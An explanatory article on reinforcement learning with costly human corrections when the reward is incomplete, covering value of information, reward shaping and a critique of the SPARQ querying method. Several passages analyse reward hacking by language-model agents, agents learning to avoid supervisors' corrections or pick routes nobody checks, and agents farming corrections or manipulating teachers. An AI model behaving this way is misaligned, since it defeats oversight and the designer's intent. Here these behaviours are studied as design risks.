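# Reinforcement learning with costly human corrections when the reward is incomplete

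## An incomplete reward and a person who can be asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers, the reward function, therefore has to represent everything the designer wants, but designers rarely manage to write all of that down. A reward for moving a box across a room, for example, usually includes nothing about the furniture along the way. A person who scores the agent's work by eye also cannot watch every step.

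One remedy is to let the agent ask a person, who can supply a missing score, refuse permission for an action or point out a better one. The agent can then plan again with that knowledge. An agent that never asks will repeat any mistakes in its reward, but people have limited time, and constant questions would wear them out. Researchers therefore treat asking as another action, with its own penalty, and try to work out when an answer is worth that penalty.

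### The Markov decision process

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state or assigns a probability to each action.

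The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy, V(π, R), is its expected return from the starting state when the reward function is R. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A policy is optimal only relative to a reward function R, and a policy that is optimal for the wrong R may be very bad. Nothing in the model will reveal this. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that the MDP defines optimal behaviour for a given reward but leaves open where that reward came from.

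### Hidden scores, missing features and faulty proxies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguished several ways a partially specified reward can be incomplete, and later work still uses these distinctions. A designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to evaluate often. For example, an office cleaning robot cannot keep asking people whether a stray object is theirs. An objective may also cover one task and ignore the rest of the environment, so the robot may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. Or the objective may contain a loophole, an easy way to score well that defeats its purpose. The robot may, for instance, switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

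In the mildest case, the reward exists but the agent does not see it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, imagine a supervisor who scores the agent and then leaves. The agent receives no more scores, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) let the agent see the reward only if it accepts a penalty, though the reward accrues either way. Their example is a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it requires an expensive medical test.

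Here the agent needs a person to rate what it has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number, from 1 to 10 in its experiments, and a comparison as a judgement about which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find them easier to give than ratings, but a comparison does not show how much better the preferred behaviour was.

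Missing features are harder to deal with because the agent receives a reward at every step, and nothing in that number shows that a feature is missing. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She didn't consider lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through any lava it meets.

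Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why omissions of this kind can do considerable harm on average. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, the reward refers to only J of them (J < L), and limited resources force trade-offs. If the agent's optimisation settles at a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the agent could still lower one to gain more reward.

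Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. If the omitted attributes can fall much further, and gains in the others cannot make up for the loss, there is no limit to how much worse off the person can end up. The theorem concerns an agent that optimises without end, unlike a robot crossing one room. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who revises the objective at intervals can end up better off, which is the theoretical case for corrections.

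When the reward is missing a feature, it is natural for the person to answer by saying whether the agent may change that feature. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent whose quickest path to a switch dirties a carpet. The agent doesn't know whether that is allowed, so it asks which features of the room it may change. A person could also volunteer the missing requirement ("keep off the carpet"), but they would have to think of it first, whereas an agent that asks permission only has to notice that its path would affect the carpet.

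A proxy reward, which stands in for the real goal, can also favor the wrong behavior in some situations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy attaches a small reward to a stepping stone on the way to the goal. The reward for reaching the goal is much larger, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays at the stepping stone forever.

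In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid puzzles with an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer intended. In a puzzle with a shortcut through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The gap widened when they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

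In the same experiments, one puzzle has a boat that should complete laps. Adding an instruction to complete laps to the prompt raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's average hidden score from −9 to 22. The reasoning version of the model reached 48 without the instruction, so the missing instruction accounted for only part of the failure.

When a proxy reward is faulty, it is often more practical for a person to supply a better action than to correct the reward, because nobody has to find the flaw in the numbers. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh) lets the agent ask which action its operator would take in a given state, including states it has not reached, and infer from the reply which rewards are plausible. An agent can also infer too much, as in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), where a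 robot that receives a correction marks every other action in that state as unacceptable, although the person may not have objected to some of them. The same work lets people label how bad an action was, since a simple refusal does not distinguish breaking a vase on a carpet, which the paper classes as mild harm, from breaking one on a hard floor, which it classes as severe.

These categories overlap because a reward with no term for carpets is also a faulty proxy wherever there is a carpet. Separating them is still useful because it shows what the agent should ask for. A score for one crossing of the carpet helps little if the agent cannot tell that the carpet was the reason for the score.

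### Queries, costs and beliefs

A query is one request by the agent for information or a correction. The human oracle is the model of the person who replies, and in much of the literature this person is always available and always right. The query cost, c, is the amount each query subtracts from the agent's return. For instance, *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) adds weighted feedback to the environment's reward and subtracts c for every query, to reflect the person's limited time and attention. The cost must be in the same units as the reward, so somebody must decide how many points of task reward a minute of human attention is worth. Anand and Saisubramanian give each form of feedback its own cost and a probability that the person will reply.

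To judge a question, the agent also needs to represent what it does not know. It usually does this with a belief over rewards, which assigns a probability to each reward function the person might really have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive such a belief by treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one. A designer picks a reward that produces good behaviour in the settings she has in mind. If those settings contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot should stay uncertain about which is right. In their grid-world tests, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously where the candidate rewards disagreed went round the lava.

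When only the reward is uncertain, a policy's average value over the agent's belief equals its value under the average reward, because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. An agent that cannot ask should therefore plan as if the average reward were the true one, as Cohn, Durfee and Singh's agent does.

### A rug, two routes and one question

Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a room. The short route crosses a rug and earns 10, while the long route goes around it and earns 7. The stated reward has no term for the rug. The robot assigns probability 0.8 to the rug not mattering and probability 0.2 to crossing it doing harm worth 10, which would reduce the short route's true reward to 0.

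| | Rug does not matter (0.8) | Crossing does harm (0.2) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Long route | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Best route once the answer is known | 10 | 7 | 9.4 |

Without asking, the robot has to choose one route for both cases, and it should cross the rug, for an expected value of 8. If a person will tell it truthfully whether the rug matters, it can go round when the rug matters and cross when it doesn't. This raises the expected value by 1.4, to 9.4, before any deduction for asking. If asking deducts 1, the robot should ask, because it still expects 8.4. If the deduction is 2, asking would reduce the expected value to 7.4, so the robot should cross without asking.

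This difference is the value of information, an idea from the decision analysis of the 1960s. For a query q with possible answers o,

VoI(q) = E_o[ max_π V(π, b_o) ] − max_π V(π, b),

where b is the present belief, b_o is the belief after answer o, and V(π, b) is the value of policy π averaged over the rewards in the belief. The agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, gave the quantity the name in their title. It is "myopic" because it counts the benefit of one question and ignores any that might follow. The calculation here is also for a single run; a robot that crosses the same room every day could use the answer again.

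Information of this kind never has negative expected value before its cost is subtracted. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves this from the fact that the agent can always ignore what it observes and act as it would have anyway.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language-model assistants, which simulate a user's possible answers before deciding whether to ask. Its equations use "value of information" for the whole expected value after the answer, 9.4 in the rug example, rather than for the gain of 1.4. The decision is the same, since 9.4 − c exceeds 8 exactly when c is below 1.4. The paper also accounts for corrections that a user may offer after the assistant has acted, which can make asking beforehand unnecessary, but these don't help if the action has already ruined the rug.

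The value of the answer depends on p, the robot's probability that crossing does harm. Below p = 0.3 the robot plans to cross, and an answer changes its plan only if it reveals harm. The robot then gets 7 instead of 0, so the answer is worth 7p. Above 0.3 the robot plans to go round, and an answer changes its plan only if it reveals that crossing is harmless. The robot then gains 3, so the answer is worth 3(1 − p). An answer about this rug is worth at most 2.1, at p = 0.3, where the two routes tie at 7.

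The value of the information is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) points out that information is useful only if it shows that a seemingly worse action is best or that the seemingly best action is not, and that its value is close to zero for an agent confident in its estimates. This holds even when the confidence is unjustified. A robot that takes its stated reward as final has p = 0, so it will cross the rug without asking, however valuable the rug is.

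The robot is most uncertain at p = 0.5, but the answer is worth only 1.5 there, less than at the peak. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object on these grounds to methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most. Cohn, Durfee and Singh had compared such a method with choosing by expected gain, using a simulated 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards. Choosing by expected gain gave the better first question at all four discount factors they tried. At 0.99, though, choosing by uncertainty had overtaken it by the fourth question, so the best single question is not always the best start to a series.

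The question is worth even less if the person is unreliable. If the answer about the rug is right 90 percent of the time, the robot's expected return after hearing it is 9.02, and the question is worth 1.02 instead of 1.4. If the answer is right only 60 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the robot should cross no matter what the person says.

The least reliable number in the example is the 0.2 probability that the rug matters, because a designer who forgot the rug has no good basis for estimating it. One alternative is to use regret, the return lost compared with a stated benchmark, which here is a robot that knows the true reward. Crossing has a regret of 0 if the rug does not matter and 7 if it does; going round has a regret of 3 or 0. Averaged over the belief, the regret of crossing is 1.4, which is again the value of a perfect answer. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation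 for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan, 2012) uses minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. The agent picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, and asks questions to reduce that maximum. If it must commit to one route, this robot goes round, with a regret of at most 3. If it may choose at random, crossing with probability 0.3 gives an expected regret of 2.1 whether or not the rug matters. Zhang and colleagues are stricter and forbid any change that the person has not explicitly allowed. Their robot would also go round, and it would ask about the rug because permission to cross, if given, would be worth 3.

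## How corrections and query costs enter the reward

The robot in the rug example could work out the value of an answer before asking because it knew both routes and had a belief about the rug. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without this knowledge and learns only from rewards, so a designer can include both the query cost and the person's answer in the reward.

Muraleedharan and Anamika do both in SPARQ (short for "selective progress-aware querying"), a method for training robots with occasional human help. At each time step t, the agent learns from

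effective rewardₜ = rₜ + λfₜ − cqₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward from the environment and fₜ is the corrective feedback, the person's answer expressed as a number. The weight λ converts feedback into units of reward. The variable qₜ is 1 if the agent asks at that step and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the query cost. When the agent doesn't ask, only rₜ remains.

In the formula, f must be a number, but Muraleedharan and Anamika define it only as corrective feedback. In their algorithm, the person replies with an action, so whoever builds the system must decide how to score that reply. They could give +1 when the person approves of the agent's choice and −1 when the person objects, or subtract the distance between the agent's action and the person's. They could also give a fixed bonus for every correction, on the grounds that corrections are useful.

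The weight λ has no natural value either. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues converted feedback of "right" or "wrong" into plus or minus a fixed number of points, and tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. When they added these points to the reward, 100 worked best in a small Pac-Man game and 1 worked best in Frogger, although both games paid 500 points for winning.

SPARQ's stated aim is to find the best pair of policies, a task policy π that chooses actions and a query policy π_q that decides when to ask. The pair should maximise

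J(π, π_q) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + λfₜ − cqₜ) ], subject to Σₜ qₜ ≤ B,

where the sums run from the first step of an episode (one attempt at the task) to its last step, T. The two policies have to fit each other, because a robot that grasps badly gains more from asking than one that grasps well. The cost c makes every query less attractive, while the budget B rules out any query beyond a fixed number, a difference that matters more when several robots share one person.

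The discount factor also applies to the query cost, so a later question reduces the agent's return less than a question asked now, even if the person's time is equally valuable at both moments. Both questions count equally against the budget.

J also rewards the agent for the feedback itself, so feedback with a positive f raises the agent's score even if the agent learns nothing from it. The answer about the rug, by contrast, was valuable only because it could change the robot's route.

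### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Muraleedharan and Anamika write that their formula "follows potential-based reward shaping principles, which preserve policy invariance". Reward shaping adds extra reward to help an agent learn faster, and policy invariance means that this addition does not change the best policy. If this were right, a designer could choose λ and c without worrying about their effect on the agent's final behavior.

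Shaping often changes the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and receives 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forwards then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go forwards and back forever, gaining a point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. They had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

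Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, which has no discounting, a step forwards still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Going forwards and back gives a total reward of -2, the same as before the designer added anything.

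The same cancellation happens over any run. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, so the discounted extra rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every state where an episode can end, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise the agent may receive a bonus for finishing in one state instead of another.

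Klassen gives the proof in terms of Q*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ].

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

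The theorem of Ng and colleagues has a converse. If F cannot be written as a difference of potentials, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with F is suboptimal without it. A small extra reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy was already ahead by more than the extra reward could make up, but the designer has to know something about the task to be sure.

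### Why the two added terms do not qualify

Suppose an agent can take the same action in the same state with or without asking first, and reaches the same next state either way. A difference of potentials depends only on the two states, so it would be the same in both cases. The query term is −c if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't, so it can be a difference of potentials only if c is zero.

A query cost that satisfied the theorem would not save a person's time, even if the state recorded each question so that asking led to a different next state. Potentials cancel over a run, so the agent would later get back any reward it lost by asking. An agent that asked fifty times would have the same total query cost as one that never asked. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a variant in which the potential may also depend on the action, but the agent must then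 add the potential back when it chooses an action. Applied to a query cost, this would cancel the cost just when the agent decides whether to ask.

An ordinary query cost can change which route is best. For example, one route might earn 10 but trigger three queries at a cost of 1 each, while another earns 8 and triggers none. The query cost reduces the first route's total to 7, so the agent should take the second.

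The feedback term generally fails too. People usually judge actions, so two actions that lead to the same state can receive different feedback. Even if feedback depended only on the states, it would have to sum to zero over any loop that brought the agent back to the same state (ignoring discounting), and people's praise and criticism do not.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. The participants saw single moves and responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock to delicious treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. Six of the moves formed a loop along the path and back through the garden. For 36 of the 39 people, the responses to these six moves added up to more than zero, with an average of 1.20. A dog that maximised this feedback would keep going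 round the loop and never enter the house.

In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The loop's average total fell to 0.67, but the total was still positive for 24 of them. Ho and colleagues conclude that most people use rewards to comment on whether an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand them that way. The participants volunteered feedback after every move and knew they were training dogs, so the size of the effect may differ for a robot that asks for feedback.

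SPARQ's formula also does not satisfy the version of the theorem for potentials that change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that each move must then use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters, but SPARQ's extra terms do not come in such pairs. Bahrpeyma also warns that the guarantee does not carry over to the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own internal progress, and SPARQ decides when to ask by measuring progress.

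Another approach converts the feedback into a potential. Bahrpeyma describes a 2015 method that did this for arbitrary advice and was claimed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other researchers later showed that it could change the best policy, and that correcting the method removed much of its benefit.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared eight ways of using a model trained to predict a person's feedback to help an agent drive a car up a hill. Turning the model's predictions into a potential had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state and hardly shows which states are better. A potential defined on states cannot distinguish between actions that lead to the same state.

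One of their more successful methods resembles SPARQ's feedback term. It adds weighted feedback to the reward but multiplies the weight by 0.98 after each episode, so about 13 percent is left after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. The designer can then expect the original reward to eventually determine the best policy. SPARQ keeps its weight λ constant. Gradually reducing λ would be a sensible fix, but reducing the query cost c would make less sense if the person's time remains just as valuable.

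### Which changes to the policy are welcome

Policy invariance is a reasonable requirement for a hint that is only supposed to speed up learning. A query cost, however, is meant to change which policy is best. If a minute of the person's attention is worth 1 point, then the route worth 8 is better than the route worth 10 with three interruptions, and the designer should want the agent to switch. The designer also wants the agent to stop asking when the answer is worth less than the person's time.

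If someone chose c only by raising it until the robot stopped asking too many questions, switching routes loses 2 points for no good reason. The stated rewards may also be incomplete. Suppose the three questions on the higher-reward route are about fragile furniture, and the other route passes equally fragile furniture where nothing triggers a question. The query cost will then make the robot prefer the route where nobody checks, without making it any more careful, and it may break something there.

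How strongly an agent learns to avoid supervision depends partly on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analysed agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen action. Agents trained with some common algorithms ignored the replacements completely, while others learned to avoid those that lowered their reward. Subtracting c from the reward each time a person steps in gives the second group a reason to avoid even helpful replacements.

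The feedback term can create the opposite problem, where the agent seeks corrections it doesn't need. Suppose every correction adds λf = 1 to the reward and every query subtracts c = 0.5. The agent then gains 0.5 each time it makes a mistake and asks for a correction, and it can repeat the mistake. With γ = 0.9 and one correction at every step, the return is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If finishing the task gives a reward of less than 5 and ends the episode, the agent gets a higher return by never finishing. With γ = 0.99, this threshold rises to 50. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes any behaviour more frequent if it has raised the return.

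A budget of five queries would limit the gain to 2.5 points per episode, and setting c at or above the largest possible λf would remove the gain. Scoring the feedback differently only changes the incentive. If the person's approval is worth +1, the agent can gain reward by asking about actions it already knows are right. If a correction counts as −1, being corrected lowers the agent's reward by 1.5 in total, which gives it a reason to avoid situations where a person might object.

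*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes the risk that an agent will repeat the actions that earn a person's reward at the expense of learning the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a related concern, that agents may manipulate their teachers into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. The dog-training study gives some evidence that an agent could exploit ordinary people's feedback in this way, although the study's dogs followed a script and could not do so.

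A more reliable solution is to keep the feedback out of the reward. Griffith and colleagues treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If a label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, their basic formula gives the probability that the action is optimal as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is about 94 percent. The agent combines these probabilities with what it has learned from the environment's reward. Labels add no points, so the agent gains nothing by collecting them for their own sake.

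Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. With perfect feedback after every action, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.54 for adding the feedback to the reward. The gap was larger in Frogger, where the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. In one Pac-Man test with worse feedback, adding it to the reward did worse than learning without feedback, while the method scored about 0. In another, with feedback of moderate quality, adding it to the reward scored slightly higher than the method, 0.17 against 0.13.

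The best overall of Knox and Stone's eight methods used the predicted feedback only to choose actions and left the reward unchanged. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also reports that influencing action choice consistently worked better than altering the learning update.

### The SPARQ algorithm

SPARQ starts with a task policy, a query budget B and three settings that the designer chooses: a threshold ε for worsening performance, a patience P and a cooldown C.

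1. The task policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The algorithm estimates recent progress, ΔJ, for example from the change in average return or in the distance to the goal.
3. It checks whether a question is allowed, which requires that some budget remains and that the cooldown from the last question has ended.
4. It also checks whether a question seems necessary, which is the case if performance has fallen by more than ε or has not improved for P steps.
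5. If a question is both allowed and necessary, the person supplies an action that replaces the proposed one. The algorithm sets q to 1, reduces the budget by 1 and starts a cooldown of C steps.
6. Otherwise the robot carries out its own action, q is 0, and any remaining cooldown gets one step shorter.
7. The algorithm computes the effective reward, stores it with the action that the robot carried out, and updates the task policy.

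The update uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience to estimate the return of each action.

The designer sets the trigger in step 4 by hand, and the algorithm does not adjust it to maximise J. The trigger does not compare the value of an answer with c, so doubling c would change what the task policy learns but would not make the trigger stricter. Muraleedharan and Anamika recommend setting the patience to one or two times the length of a typical episode, and adjusting the cooldown until the robot asks about as often as the designer wants.

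A robot can stop improving because it has already mastered the task, which is a weakness in the otherwise plausible rule of asking when progress stalls. Once the robot has mastered the task, the condition "no improvement for P steps" always holds, and the robot may ask again after every cooldown until the budget runs out. Muraleedharan and Anamika saw occasional questions after the robot had learned the task. They suggest adding a rule that stops all queries once the success rate has stayed high for a while.

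The trigger also depends on the stated reward or on another measure the designer picked. A robot that gets steadily faster at crossing a rug will show good progress if that measure ignores the rug, so it won't ask. SPARQ can detect slow learning, but it can't detect that the reward leaves something out.

The way step 7 stores experience causes another problem. When the robot asks, the algorithm stores the person's action with a reward from which it has subtracted c. Soft actor-critic then learns that the action itself is worse, although the robot could have taken it without asking and without the subtraction. Suppose the person's action earns 1.00, the robot's usual action earns 0.97, c is 0.05 and f is 0. The stored example credits the person's action with only 0.95, so the robot's usual action looks better. If the robot sometimes tries the person's action without asking, those examples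 will raise the estimate, but the average will still be below 0.97 if more than 60 percent of the examples come from queries. When λf is larger than c, the action instead looks better than it is.

A designer could avoid this by subtracting the query cost only from the query policy's reward and training the task policy on the environment's reward. Asking could also be a separate action with its own estimated return. The query cost would then lower the agent's estimate for asking without lowering its estimate for the recommended action.

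The budget may limit the distortion. The equation for J caps the number of queries in one episode, but the algorithm sets the budget B once and never resets it, so as written it covers all of training. Once the budget runs out, every new experience carries only the environment's reward, though older experience still affects learning while it remains in the store. If the budget were reset each episode, the distortion could continue indefinitely.

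### The cube-picking experiment

Muraleedharan and Anamika tested SPARQ on a simulated UR5, an industrial robot arm, which had to reach and grasp a cube placed at random on a table. The robot observed the cube's position and chose a target position for its gripper. It received 1 point for a successful grasp, plus a potential-based shaping reward for getting closer to the cube. The shaping reward can have the form the theorem requires because distance is a property of the state, but this reasoning does not extend to the terms for feedback and queries.

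Agents trained for 50,000 steps under four query policies: never ask, ask at random with a fixed probability, follow SPARQ's rule, or ask at every step. The cost-adjusted return uses a query cost of 0.05.

| Query policy | Success rate | Queries per success | Budget used | Cost-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0 | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 0.63 | 12.6% | 196.6 |
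| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 1.33 | 26.6% | 198.4 |

Human help clearly made a difference in this task. Muraleedharan and Anamika's main result is that SPARQ matched the success rate of always asking with half as many queries. But asking at random also matched that success rate, with slightly fewer queries and a slightly higher return than SPARQ. Always asking had the highest return. The experiment supports asking less often, but it doesn't show that SPARQ's trigger picks better moments than chance.

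The query cost had almost no effect on these scores. If the returns are averages per episode, query costs totaled about 0.07 per episode for always asking and 0.03 for SPARQ, while their returns differed by 6. SPARQ made 0.67 fewer queries per episode, so it would overtake always asking only if each query cost about 9 points, 180 times the cost in the experiment. Random asking would overtake always asking at about 2.6 points per query. SPARQ would not overtake random asking at any query cost, because it had a lower return and asked slightly more often.

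These estimates assume that the agents would behave the same way if c were higher, which is doubtful for SPARQ because a higher c would distort its stored rewards more. It is also unclear whether the returns are per episode, since a successful grasp earns only 1 point and Muraleedharan and Anamika don't explain how the returns reach almost 200. If the returns are totals over many episodes, the break-even values of c would be correspondingly lower.

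The percentages imply a nominal budget of five queries per episode, and none of the policies came close to using all five. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when queries run short. If the agent that always asked really did ask at every step, its episodes lasted only 1.33 steps on average, so the timing of a query could make little difference.

Muraleedharan and Anamika give a similar explanation for the success of random asking. The task is simple, the shaping already guides the robot towards the cube, and questions at many moments are about equally helpful. They report that the robot learned faster and more steadily with SPARQ than with random asking, and that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly over training, which might be less tiring for a person. They expect SPARQ's advantage to grow in harder tasks, but they tested only this one and leave repeated training runs and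 real robots to future work. Without repeated runs, the 4.2-point difference between SPARQ and random asking could be due to chance.

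## Prices, budgets and shared human attention

SPARQ had both a price per question and a budget, but in its only experiment the price was too small to matter and the budget never ran out. When a limit affects the agent, its form matters as well as its size. Designers limit questions in four main ways. In the table, N is the number of questions in a run, and V is the expected return from the task, including any gain from acting on the answers.

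| Limit | The agent's problem |
|---|---|
| Price per query | Maximise V − c·E[N] |
| Hard cap | Maximise V, with N ≤ B in every run |
| Expected cap | Maximise V, with E[N] ≤ B |
| Required result | Minimise E[N], with a result that meets a stated standard |

A price per question suits a designer who can say what a person's time is worth in units of reward. A hard cap only requires the designer to know how many questions a person will tolerate. A cap on the expected number of questions makes sense when the same person answers questions from many runs and cares about the total. Minimising the number of questions suits tasks where the result must meet a fixed requirement, such as finding a plan that is certain to be safe.

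### Three doubts

Suppose the robot from the rug example now has three rooms to cross. Each room has a rug, a short route worth 10 and a long route worth 7, and crossing a rug may do harm of 10. The probabilities of harm are 0.3, 0.2 and 5/6, so answers about the rugs are worth 2.1, 1.4 and 0.5 respectively. An answer about one rug gives no information about the others, so these values add up.

| Questions asked | Total value | Value of the last question | Prices with the same effect |
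|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | Above 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

If each question has a price of c, the robot asks about every rug whose answer is worth more than c. If it has a budget instead, it asks about the rugs whose answers are worth the most until the budget runs out. A budget of one question therefore has the same effect as any price between 1.4 and 2.1, and a budget of two has the same effect as any price between 0.5 and 1.4.

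The price and the budget match only for these three rugs. If the designer sets a price of 1.5 and the robot moves to a building with ten rugs whose answers are worth 1.8 each, it will ask ten questions, while a budget of one would allow only one. In a building where no answer is worth more than 0.1, the robot would ask nothing at that price but would still ask one question under the budget. A designer should therefore prefer the budget if the main worry is overloading the person, and the price if it is pointless questions.

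### Turning an expected cap into a price

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with a limit on the expected total of some cost, which here is the number of queries. The usual way to solve it is to subtract a penalty for exceeding the limit:

L(π, c) = V(π) − c(E_π[N] − B), with c ≥ 0.

This expression is the Lagrangian, and c is its Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed c, the term cB is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising V(π) − c·E_π[N]. This is an ordinary MDP in which a penalty of c per query replaces the cap on the expected number of queries.

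The designer still has to find the right c. This is easier because a higher price never makes an optimal agent ask more. Suppose policy 1 is optimal at price c₁ and policy 2 is optimal at a higher price c₂. Then

V₁ − c₁N₁ ≥ V₂ − c₁N₂ and V₂ − c₂N₂ ≥ V₁ − c₂N₁,

where N₁ and N₂ are the expected numbers of queries. Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0, so N₂ cannot be larger than N₁. The designer can therefore raise c while the agent asks too often and lower it when the agent has queries to spare.

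If the policy that is optimal at price c makes exactly B queries on average, it is also the best policy among those that average at most B. Any rival with value V′ and N′ ≤ B average queries satisfies V′ − cN′ ≤ V − cB, where V is the optimal policy's value before query costs, so V′ is at most V. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the technique "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though it may not find one for every problem. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves the same correspondence for choosing which costly samples to take, provided that an optimal policy at the right price uses up the expected budget.

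Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, used this idea to train language-model agents for simulated household tasks with ambiguous instructions. The agents could request help from a stronger model or a search procedure, which stood in for more expensive help. Success earned 1 and each request cost r. The value of a policy then splits into two parts, S − rM, where S is the (discounted) chance of success and M is the (discounted) expected number of requests. The agent should ask when

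r < Δp/ΔM,

where Δp is the increase in the chance of success from asking now and ΔM is the increase in expected requests. ΔM need not be 1, because help now can make later requests more or less likely. If asking raises the chance of success by 0.1 but adds only 0.5 requests on average, it is worth a price of up to 0.2.

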